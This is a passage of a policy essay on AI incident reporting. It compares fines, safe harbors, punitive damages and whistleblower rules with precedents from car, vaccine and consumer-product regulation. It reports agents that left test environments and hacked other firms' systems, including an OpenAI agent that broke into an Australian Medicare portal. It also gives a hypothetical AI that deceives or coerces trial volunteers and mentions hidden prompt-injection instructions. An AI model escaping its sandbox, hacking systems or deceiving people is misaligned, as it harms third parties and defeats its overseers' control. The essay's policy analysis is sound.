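European regulators have given companies less reason to expect leniency. The AI Office was already investigating the Hugging Face breach when Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems.

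The investigations do not show that the Commission is punishing candour. The companies that the agents broke into knew or could have found out, so silence might have led to the same investigations later and in worse circumstances. A regulator that learns of agents breaking into other firms also has to ask how it happened. The EPA investigates companies that report themselves when it needs to, and still gives them the discount.

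Europe has no published discount for companies that report their own infringements. Under the AI Act, national authorities must consider whether the company itself notified them of the infringement when they set a fine. The separate article on fines for general-purpose models, the one that matters to Anthropic and OpenAI, has no such provision. It requires the Commission to weigh the gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the company has made. The Commission could still reduce a fine for a company that came forward, but a lawyer advising a company after an incident can't say how much reporting it would reduce a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission could publish a guideline stating the size of the reduction before it decides these cases.

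### Safe harbors for AI developers

Most proposals for an AI safe harbor reward something other than reporting an incident. GovAI's brief is the exception, and recommends piloting safe harbor arrangements to encourage candid, early reports. A pilot makes sense because it is uncertain whether relief works. For example, a state could offer relief for two years to companies that report near misses, then compare the reports it receives with those it received before. GovAI also wants developers to plan how they will fix failures and regulators to check that they do, which would serve the same purpose as the EPA's conditions on correction and prevention.

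The RISE Act, a US Senate bill that Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would offer much more relief for different conduct. It would give AI developers immunity from civil claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer makes a mistake while using their product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish a description of the model, the instructions that govern its behaviour, and its known limits and failures. The immunity does not cover recklessness or fraud.

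Under the bill, a developer that discovers a significant new way in which its product fails must update these documents within 30 days or risk losing the immunity. This rewards developers for telling customers about faults, but the immunity takes away the victim's claim against the developer. An injured patient would have to recover from the doctor, who may have had no way of noticing the error. The bill would probably not help the software company, because the person who gave the agent its instructions was a clerk.

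California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in spring 2025, would have given developers of certified AI models a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified models that met their safety standards, and would have depended on fees from the companies they judged. Because a developer would have gained this protection before any incident, it would have had a reason to meet the standards but little reason to report a later failure, especially if it might lose its certificate over the failure. Such a scheme could encourage disclosure only if a developer had to report incidents promptly to keep its certificate and didn't lose it just for reporting one.

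### Should a report reduce punitive damages?

No agency can waive punitive damages, but a legislature can limit them. In the worked example, the deletion did $10m of harm. Suppose the sentence about the March test would lead a jury to add $20m in punitive damages. Staying silent would then cost the company $12m on average, including the sanction for concealment, while reporting would cost it $30.5m. Waiving the regulator's $3m penalty would barely matter. If the law also barred punitive damages for companies that report, reporting would cost $9.5m and the company would report. Patients would recover $9m on average instead of $2m.

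This result is better than the one under privilege. The company still pays for nearly all the harm it does, so it has good reason to add the confirmation step, and the patient's lawyer can read the memo. Reducing the damages also fits the economic case for raising them when harm often goes undetected, because a company that reports has made its harm traceable.

But courts also award punitive damages because some conduct deserves punishment. The company delayed a fix it knew about to keep a release date, and many people would think it should still be punished for that, even if it promptly reported the failure. If reporting removed punitive damages entirely, a company could knowingly release a faulty agent and plan to avoid them by filing a report.

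Some experimental evidence supports the claim that jurors punish companies for what they know. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave several hundred adults eligible for jury service different versions of a case about a car maker. In each, the company had decided against a safety improvement and people had died. In some versions, it had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save, as US regulators do when they write safety rules. The mock jurors treated the company more harshly when it had done this analysis. Awards tended to be larger when the company had put a higher value on each life, perhaps because jurors took the figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to get the company's attention.

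If real juries behave the same way, a company is safer not studying a risk it may decide to accept. If an AI developer calculates how often its agent will delete the wrong file and releases the agent anyway, a plaintiff can use that calculation to argue that the developer knowingly accepted the risk.

The experiment is limited, however, because its participants read a summary and answered alone, without hearing witnesses or deliberating. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the Supreme Court declined to rely on a wider group of jury experiments to which Viscusi contributed, because Exxon had funded part of that research. More importantly for incident reporting, the car maker in the experiment had analysed the risk and then done nothing, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a company that reported a failure, warned customers and paid for repairs. Jurors may be more lenient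 towards such a company, since the Supreme Court has instructed judges reviewing punitive awards to consider whether the harm resulted from trickery or deceit. An experiment that varied only whether the company had come forward would be cheap to run and more useful to legislators than Viscusi's.

US competition law already offers a partial version of this relief. A company that joins a price-fixing cartel normally owes its victims three times their losses, and can also be held liable for losses from other members' sales. A 2004 law removes the punitive part of the award for a member that wins leniency from the Justice Department by confessing and then helps the victims' lawyers recover damages. That member owes only the actual losses from its own sales.

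The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that the total number of leniency applications had changed little since the law passed, though more of the successful ones concerned cartels that the department had not known about. A similar law might have even less effect on AI companies. Cartel members hurry to confess because only the first gets full leniency and any of the others might confess first. A developer does not face that pressure if no one else knows about its agent's failure.

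### When a small accident reveals a large risk

Some scholars want larger punitive damages for AI companies. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) starts from the problem that the worst disasters would cost more than any developer owns or could insure, and might leave no courts to award damages.

Weil proposes charging developers for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In one of his examples, an AI system recruiting for a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some are hurt. The developer can compensate these people. But the accident also shows that the developer released a system that will deceive people to achieve its goal, and was lucky to learn this from a smaller accident. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the catastrophe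 the system might have caused, without requiring proof of malice or recklessness. The award would be largest where the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. A developer whose agent mistook incomplete records for duplicates would owe little extra, since a confirmation step in a patient database does little to prevent catastrophes.

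Suppose, for example, that releasing an agent carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $100m. Suppose also that there is a one-in-ten chance that the same fault first causes an accident that does $10m of harm. If the court would add $1bn in punitive damages after that accident, the developer faces $100m in expected punitive damages before release, which equals the expected harm to others from the disaster.

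This assumes that the accident comes to light. Suppose, as with the deletion, that a claim is 90% likely if the developer reports the accident and discovery is 20% likely if it doesn't. Reporting then costs the developer about $909m on average, and staying silent costs about $202m. The developer therefore stays silent, and the expected charge before release falls from $100m to $20m. An extra sanction for concealment would have to exceed $3.5bn to make reporting cheaper. The proposal depends on courts hearing about warning accidents, but it gives developers a very strong reason to hide them, and these are also the accidents that other developers would most want to know about.

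There are several ways to reduce this conflict, and all of them cost something:

- **A discount for reporting.** If a developer that reported owed about $210m in punitive damages instead of $1bn, reporting would be slightly cheaper than silence. But the expected charge before release would be only about $19m, so the developer would have little more reason to take care than if it had planned to hide the accident.
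- **A much larger award against those who hide.** If a silent developer owed $5bn when someone found out and a reporting developer owed $1.1bn, it would report, and the expected charge would be back to about $99m. This works only for a developer that has more than $5bn. The award would also be 500 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional. Weil argues that courts should count the harm that might have happened, which would make the ratio far smaller, but no court has accepted an AI disaster as part of that sum.
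- **A charge before any accident.** Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. A government could go further and make them pay a yearly levy based on the risk of each model, which they would owe whether or not they reported anything. Somebody would have to estimate the one-in-10,000, and the best evidence for that would be past incidents. If each report raised next year's levy, some of the reason for silence would return.
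- **Punitive damages only where outsiders found the accident.** Punitive damages would discourage little disclosure in a case like the Hugging Face breach, where the developer cannot count on secrecy. But a developer would escape the charge for every accident it managed to confess in time, however alarming.

The larger award is the most attractive of these in theory but the hardest to put into practice. The conflict mostly disappears for near misses, since they have no victim who could ask for punitive damages. A legislature that liked Weil's proposal could adopt it for accidents and still give full relief for reported near misses, which reveal the same risks.

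### Paying victims without a lawsuit

If victims could be compensated without suing, reporting a failure would do less financial harm to a company, and they would not have to prove what its engineers knew. The United States has such a system for vaccines. In the 1980s, lawsuits over side effects drove some manufacturers out of the market, and in 1986 Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program.

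People who believe that a covered vaccine injured them file a petition against the government in the Court of Federal Claims, where specialist judges called special masters decide it. They do not have to prove fault. If the injury is on an official table and began within a set time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise they must prove causation. The government pays the awards from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it prevents. Awards have totalled more than $5bn, and compensation for pain and suffering cannot exceed $250,000. Petitioners must normally go through the programme before suing the manufacturer. If they reject its decision they can sue, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot claim the vaccine's design was defective.

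The 1986 law also links punitive damages to disclosure. A manufacturer that has complied with the federal rules for its vaccine does not owe punitive damages unless it committed fraud, intentionally withheld information about the vaccine's safety or effectiveness, or otherwise broke the law. A safety problem alone does not remove this protection. The law also required health workers and manufacturers to report certain injuries after vaccination, so Congress has already combined mandatory reporting, no-fault compensation and a limit on punitive damages in one statute.

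An AI fund would be harder to run than the vaccine programme. Vaccines are few and standardised, and researchers can compare millions of people who received one with people who did not. Nobody could write a table of the injuries that office agents cause, because the next agent will do different tasks and fail in different ways. Special masters would have to decide causation case by case, and disputed petitions in the vaccine programme can take years.

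The fund would also weaken the incentive to take care. A vaccine maker pays the same tax per dose regardless of its safety record. If AI companies all paid the same levy, the software company would save nothing by adding its confirmation step. Charging companies with more incidents a higher levy would restore the incentive, but each report would then cost the company money again. New Zealand, which replaced most personal injury lawsuits with a public compensation scheme in 1974, still lets victims sue for punitive damages. This preserves some deterrent against outrageous conduct but leaves companies exposed to the most damaging kind of lawsuit.

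A narrower fund would avoid some of these difficulties. It could pay only people with physical injuries, up to a fixed amount, and only when the company that caused the harm was bankrupt or nobody could identify whose agent was responsible. The patient given penicillin would still claim first against the software company. A legislature could then reduce fines and punitive damages for companies that report without worrying that a small start-up's victims would get nothing.

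### A sample clause

A legislature could combine the better parts of these schemes in a clause like this:

> A firm that reports an incident owes no regulatory penalty for the failure that caused it, and no punitive damages in a claim arising from it, if it meets four conditions. First, it must have notified the agency within 72 hours of when any employee had good reason to suspect the incident, and before an outsider had raised it with the firm or the agency. Second, within 30 days it must have filed a complete report of what it knew, including earlier tests and incidents involving the same fault, and it must have corrected the report when it learned more. Third, it must have stopped the harm from continuing, warned affected customers at once and repaired the fault within 60 days. Fourth, the firm must not have intended the harm, and no manager can have knowingly left the fault unrepaired.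 This clause does not reduce compensatory damages, and the agency may recover any money the firm saved or earned by delaying a repair.

Congress would have to pass the clause for its limit on punitive damages to apply nationwide, since most of these claims arise under state law. Unlike the EPA's policy, the clause doesn't exclude incidents that caused serious harm.

Suppose the testers had seen nothing in March. The agent deletes the clinics' records, an engineer works out why two days later, and the company notifies the agency the next morning. It switches off bulk deletion for every customer and adds the confirmation step within a month. The company meets every condition, so it owes no penalty. The patient recovers full compensation and can use the report to prove the case. But a jury would probably not have awarded punitive damages against a company that had no warning, so the clause saves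 it only the $3m penalty. With the figures used earlier, reporting still costs the company $9.5m and staying silent costs $8m. To make reporting less expensive than silence, the extra sanction for concealment would have to rise from $30m to more than $37.5m.

**A repeated known failure.** Six months later the agent wipes the dental practice's records, because the confirmation step has reached only some customers. The company reports within a day. It fails the fourth condition if a manager knew that the dentist's version still had the fault and let it run. It has also broken the third condition for the first incident, so it loses the relief it earned then. This is harsh, and it leaves the company nothing to gain by reporting the second incident. The agency could offer a quarter off its fine for a prompt report, a smaller version of the EPA's two-step discount. The discount should not extend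 to punitive damages, because a company that could report the same fault every six months and pay only compensation would have little reason to finish the repair.

The original story, in which the testers saw the fault in March and the team put off the fix, is closer to this case than to the first. Relief depends on who decided to keep the release date. If a manager knew about the fault and kept the date anyway, the company gets no relief. If the testers' finding never reached a manager, the company qualifies, which could tempt managers to avoid hearing bad news. The clause could address this by treating managers as knowing whatever they would have learned from a reasonable system for passing on test results.

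Two weeks after the deletion, a journalist who has spoken to a clinic asks the company for comment. That afternoon the company sends the agency a full and accurate report. The company gets no relief because it missed the 72-hour deadline and an outsider raised the incident first. The report is still useful to the agency, but the public was about to learn of the incident anyway.

The software company would keep its relief, however, if it had sent a two-line notice on the third day and was still investigating when the journalist called, as long as the complete report arrived within 30 days. The Justice Department similarly lets cartel members reserve their place with a "marker" while they gather evidence. A short first notice also spares engineers from writing about causes before they understand them, and its time stamp shows whether the company reported before the journalist called.

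## Penalising silence and false reports

Even with the sample clause, the software company does better by hiding the deletion unless concealment would cost it more than $37.5m on top of damages. Relief for firms that report therefore does little without a believable penalty for those that don't. US makers of cars and consumer products have long had a legal duty to report dangers, and their record suggests what makes such a duty credible.

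### Crash reports for automated cars

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Its Standing General Order applies to named carmakers, software suppliers and robotaxi operators. It covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road.

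The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it or during it. The company then has five days to report if

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment,
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or anyone else outside a car,
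- an airbag went off, or
- a vehicle needed towing (automated driving systems only).

Less serious crashes involving automated driving systems go into monthly reports, mainly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 or the automated car hit something.

These triggers apply no matter who or what caused the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting by blaming the other driver. It also can't wait for its lawyers to finish investigating, because the five days start when it has "notice", which includes unverified information from any source, even a newspaper story or a lawsuit.

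But a company doesn't have to report a crash it has no notice of. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's public guide to the crash data, warns that a maker whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits for owners to complain. The order doesn't require anyone to collect that detailed data, so companies still have some incentive not to.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month with the companies' names. A company can ask it to withhold only the narrative, the software version, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. California, New York and Illinois exempt AI incident reports from public-records requests. NHTSA is this open because the police already make most details of a crash available. This is rarely true of an AI incident.

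The reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas in October 2024, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The fine for a late, incomplete or false report is up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139m for a related series of violations. A single missing report would take nearly 14 years to reach the cap, so the fine is a serious threat only to a company that hides many crashes.

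### What Cruise left out

The best-known violation of the order involved Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her, then stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour.

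The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a recording that showed it, but a technical fault kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report, which the order then required within one day. The report had to cover events both before and after the crash. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, it omitted the dragging, and so did another report filed ten days after the crash. Cruise had given NHTSA the full video on the first day, but its written reports did not mention the dragging until the following month.

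Cruise told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, by phone that the car had stopped immediately on impact. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) records that CPUC staff asked for video on 5 October and received the full version on 19 October. On 24 October, Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators.

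| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of its permit for driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500, the maximum, at $7,500 for each of 15 days |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5m, a plan to improve its reporting, and at least two years of closer oversight |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement to defer prosecution |

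The fines came to about $2.1m, but the suspension cost far more. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide and, as Newsday reported, recalled all 950 of its cars. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10bn. Nobody can say how much of that loss was due to the omission, because the Department of Motor Vehicles had also concluded that the cars were unsafe.

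Accounts differ on whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, found that employees had not intentionally misled regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contained almost nothing about how the two companies had dealt with each other. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation.

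The California commission didn't have to settle this question, because under its rules a company can break the duty of candour by leaving out an essential fact, regardless of intent. An AI law could apply the same rule to fines and require proof of intent only for criminal charges. If the software company reported that its agent had confused incomplete records with duplicates but left out the March test, the agency could fine it without finding out who had deleted the sentence.

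NHTSA discovered the omission by watching Cruise's own video, which it had requested. An AI developer's logs could also reveal omissions. The state laws require only a short statement, but they could require the relevant logs too. Checking the logs would take longer than watching Cruise's 45-second video, because an agent may run for days.

US regulators also cannot suspend a frontier AI developer's permit, the sanction that hurt the robotaxi company Cruise most, because AI developers don't need one. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, but only to prevent an imminent catastrophe, not to punish a developer for hiding an incident. The European Commission has a stronger threat because it can restrict a model's sale.

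### Early warnings and the ignition switch

Carmakers have wider reporting duties too. In 1998 Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, told NHTSA about 21 claims involving failed Firestone tyres. The agency opened an investigation only in 2000, after a Houston television station broadcast the story, and eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths. Congress responded that year with the TREAD Act. Larger manufacturers must now send NHTSA quarterly data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, so that it can spot patterns before anyone admits a defect. Under a separate rule, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists.

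Quarterly counts would suit AI agents well, because a company can report 400 complaints about lost files without discussing fault. But the car data have gaps. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a filing that justifies the crash order, notes that a manufacturer does not have to report a death under the early-warning rules unless somebody has already alleged a defect.

The worst failure of these rules involved General Motors. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so investigators comparing cars from different years could not easily see the change. The company began its recall only in February 2014 and extended it to about 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund accepted claims for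 124 deaths.

General Motors admitted that some of its staff had known by the spring of 2012 that a faulty ignition switch could stop airbags from working. It had therefore missed the five-day deadline for reporting the defect by more than a year and a half. NHTSA fined it $35m, which was the legal maximum at the time and about two hours of the company's sales. In 2015 it paid another $900m to settle a criminal case.

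NHTSA could have acted sooner. By 2007 it had a Wisconsin state trooper's report that connected the switch to the airbags in a fatal crash, but it decided not to investigate. The unannounced change of 2006 was discovered after the parents of Brooke Melton, a nurse who died in a Cobalt in 2010, sued, and an engineer working for their lawyer took switches apart. Even a legal duty, large fines and a stream of data had not exposed the defect before the family's lawsuit.

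Honda left 1,729 claims of death or injury out of its early-warning reports over 11 years and blamed mistakes in data entry and computer coding. In 2015 it agreed to pay $70m for that and other reporting failures. An AI developer that sorts millions of complaints automatically could make the same mistake, so an agency should sometimes compare a developer's reported totals with the complaints it received.

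### Hazardous products and the limits on publicity

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a product that breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. "Immediately" means within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product meets one of these conditions. A firm that is unsure can normally take up to ten working days to investigate. The duty can arise before anyone has been hurt, so it covers some near misses.

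The maximum civil penalty in 2026 is $120,000 per violation and $17.15m for a related series of violations. Peloton began receiving reports in December 2018 that people and objects were being pulled under one of its treadmill models. By the time it told the commission in March 2021, it had more than 150 reports, including one of a child's death. It paid about $19m in 2023, $16m of it for reporting late and the rest for distributing recalled machines.

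Individuals can go to prison for failing to report under the Act. In 2023 a jury convicted two executives whose companies had sold dehumidifiers prone to catching fire. They were the first individuals convicted of this offence, and each was sentenced to more than three years. Unlike a fine, prison can also deter the managers of a company with few assets.

In return for these duties, the Act restricts what the commission can publish. Section 6(b) generally requires it to give a company 15 days to comment before releasing information that identifies its product, and to take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair. Section 15(b) reports have stronger protection. The commission normally cannot release one unless the company agrees, has accepted a plan to fix the problem, or faces a formal complaint, with exceptions for urgent dangers and suspected violations.

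Confidentiality makes it safer for a company to report early, but customers may keep using the product without a warning. In 2019 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission accidentally sent Consumer Reports data that included manufacturers' names. The magazine linked Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play infant sleeper to at least 32 deaths, and the company recalled 4.7 million sleepers within days. An AI law that keeps reports confidential should let the agency warn users at once about a fault that is still hurting people.

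### Raising the chance of discovery

Suppose the software company hides the deletion, which did $10m of harm, and the only extra penalty is a $1m fine like the maximum in California. With a 20% chance of discovery, silence costs the company $2.2m on average. Tripling the fine raises that to $2.6m, but doubling the chance of discovery raises it to $4.4m. Raising the chance of discovery has the larger effect because discovery exposes the company to the victims' claims as well as the fine.

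Legislators find it easier to raise a fine than to make discovery more likely, but most AI laws still set low fines. The state fines apply to developers with at least $500m in annual revenue. A developer of that size takes in $1m about every 18 hours, and one with $50bn in revenue takes in the same amount about every 11 minutes. If the larger developer hid an incident for 30 days, the FRONTIER Act's daily fine would total $30m, or about five hours' revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5bn, or about 11 days' revenue.

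Revenue isn't a perfect yardstick, since a firm compares the fine with what disclosure would cost it, which might be a $200m contract.

### The Medicare portal

A fine for late reporting can do little about late discovery, as the Australian breach mentioned earlier shows. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked the Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

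OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address for public tip-offs. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports officials' anger at the delay.

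The three months divide into 54 days before OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach, 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, and nine days inside the Australian government. A 72-hour reporting deadline that started when the developer knew of the breach would have removed most of the 29 days. To shorten the 54 days, a law would have to make developers review their agents' logs promptly. Most of the last nine days were spent confirming the weakness and passing the news up through the government, so a closely watched inbox would have saved only about a day and a half.

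Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed the breach, so OpenAI could probably have kept quiet. A large fine for the whole three months would punish a company for finding an old incident in its own records, and the next developer might decide not to search. A fine for only the 29 days would avoid that problem.

### Who exposes silence

Regulators can sometimes catch late reports without outside help. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had filed many crash reports several months or more after the crashes. That October, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed more than 100 of these reports and asked Tesla to explain each delay. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash described in a newspaper. Early information suggested faults in the cars' communication modules and in Tesla's data systems, so the delays may not have been deliberate. But NHTSA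 could ask these questions only because it knew when the crashes had happened, and the public sees car crashes more often than it sees an AI agent's mistakes.

Most other discoveries depend on people outside the government. Victims have the strongest motive to investigate, as the Meltons did, but someone harmed by an AI system may not know that one was involved. Patients have a chance to find out if their clinic must tell them when an AI agent has altered their records.

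Outside researchers can test a product without waiting for an accident. In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University measured Volkswagen diesels on the road and found emissions far above those in official tests, which led to the discovery that the company had programmed its cars to cheat. AI researchers can run similar tests on a public model, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one. This restriction matters because the agents in the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches were both internal.

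Insurers hear about incidents because companies must normally report a claim promptly if they want it paid. They see patterns across many customers, as Boyden did with the tyres. But they owe those customers confidentiality, so a law would have to require or allow them to pass on counts of AI claims. Boyden's warning had no effect for two years because nobody at the agency followed it up.

Staff elsewhere in an industry can also report incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the federal database and added information to another 7%. The gain was modest because pilots and airlines already reported most collisions. The gain should be larger for AI, where firms have more reason to stay silent.

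### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees are the most likely source of information about failures that nobody outside a developer can see. The engineer who wrote the memo, for example, knows about the March test.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them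 anyway.

These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who saw evidence of a cover-up would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a breach of the law. That law wouldn't necessarily protect an employee who disclosed the Hugging Face breach, since state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it. A narrow definition of a reportable incident therefore weakens employees' protection as well as firms' duty to report.

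The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public, including employees, report confidentially to the Commerce Department. But it does not protect employees from dismissal for reporting, although an earlier discussion draft did. The Act would probably displace California's reporting duties while preserving the state's employee protections, so employees could no longer rely on a breach of those duties to claim those protections. Congress could solve this by restoring the draft's protections.

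A 2015 law also lets NHTSA pay car industry whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases with more than $1m in sanctions. In 2021 it paid more than $24m to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had revealed that Hyundai and Kia were slow to recall cars with faulty engines. At the same rates, a $1m California fine would yield a reward of at most $300,000, which might not tempt someone with several million dollars of unvested shares. A state that wanted to use rewards would need higher fines or a separate fund.

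### Do harsh penalties make reports worse?

A company that could face a criminal charge over one sentence in a report will have lawyers check every sentence, and the lawyers may remove anything that isn't strictly required. Fear of penalties can also make internal records less candid. In a 2008 presentation, General Motors told employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" when writing about problems with cars. GM was probably as worried about lawsuits as about regulators, but larger penalties would add to the same fear. Companies may also protect themselves by reporting everything, as banks did with suspicious transactions.

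One partial solution is to punish firms for leaving out facts they know, but not for mistaken explanations. Under the crash order, a company that lacks some of the required information must file what it has and add important new details later. In 2025, NHTSA also dropped the one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes. Companies had complained that they needed staff on call every weekend and that rushed reports were more likely to be wrong, and NHTSA often did not follow up for several days.

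The TREAD Act also encourages corrections. It allows up to 15 years in prison for misleading NHTSA about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone. But a person who did not know that the false report would lead to such harm can escape this penalty by correcting it, normally within 30 days. Cruise's staff would have had a clear reason to fix their first report if leaving out information had carried a large fine that they could avoid by correcting the report within, say, a week.

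Excessive reporting comes mostly from badly chosen triggers. In 2025 NHTSA kept the fines in its crash-reporting order but stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, removed the monthly form that companies filed when they had nothing to report, and set a damage threshold for minor crashes. It now estimates that the order takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, though part of the fall reflects better estimates and more practice.

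These changes do less for voluntary reports. If a developer can be fined for inaccurately describing a near miss it had no duty to report, its lawyers will advise it not to report the near miss. Penalties for careless errors should therefore apply only to mandatory reports, while deliberate lies should remain punishable in both kinds of report.

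## Sharing lessons between competing firms

Even if the penalties work and the software company promptly sends the agency an accurate report on the deletion, a competitor whose agent has the same fault is no safer until somebody tells its engineers about it.

The nuclear industry failed to pass on a lesson from one plant to another before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, and misleading instrument readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. Nothing serious happened, because the reactor was running at low power and the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission knew about the event. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, warned in a memo that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, and urged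 the company to send its customers clearer instructions. By March 1979 no such instructions had reached Three Mile Island, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

The AI reporting laws could leave the same gap. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. A competitor will not learn from a count of incidents that it should check how its agent handles blank fields. The office may not have that detail either, since a developer can comply with a "short and plain statement". The Cyber Safety Review Board used to publish detailed accounts of major hacks, but nobody has replaced it.

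### Why firms keep lessons to themselves

Suppose turning the memo into a clear account for others would cost the company $300,000 in engineers' and lawyers' time, and the account would save each of five competitors $1m. The six companies together would gain $4.7m, but the company that wrote the account would lose $300,000. If all six wrote up one failure a year, each would spend $300,000 and save $5m. But each would do slightly better by reading the other five accounts and not writing its own, and if they all reason that way, none of them will share anything.

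A private information-sharing group can deal with free riding by expelling members who don't contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, requires its members to share a minimum amount. The main US law on sharing cyber threat information, however, does not permit federal agencies to withhold such information from a company because the company has sent them none.

A rival could also learn from the account which tools the agent uses and how it stores information, and the rival's sales staff could show the account to the clinics. If an outsider can trigger the fault, for example by hiding an instruction in a document that the agent reads, attackers can also learn from the account how to do it.

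Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to sharing lessons than companies sometimes suggest. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to violate it. The legal risk comes from what competitors might agree to do with the information. If six developers learned that their models shared a dangerous ability and agreed not to release new models until they had a fix, they would be agreeing to restrict what they sell. Their good intentions might not protect them, since in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to unsafe work.

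### When a warning becomes evidence

Receiving a lesson has legal consequences too. Suppose a competitor gets the account of the deletion, nobody reads it, and a month later the competitor's agent wipes a pharmacy's records. The victims' lawyers can use the account to prove notice, as the plaintiffs did against Tesla with the earlier Autopilot crashes. If the harm is $10m and the chance of discovery is 20%, the competitor's expected liability without the warning is $2m. If the ignored warning leads a jury to add $20m in punitive damages, the expected liability rises to $6m.

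This triples a company's incentive to act on a warning it has received, but it also gives companies that don't expect to act a reason to avoid receiving warnings.

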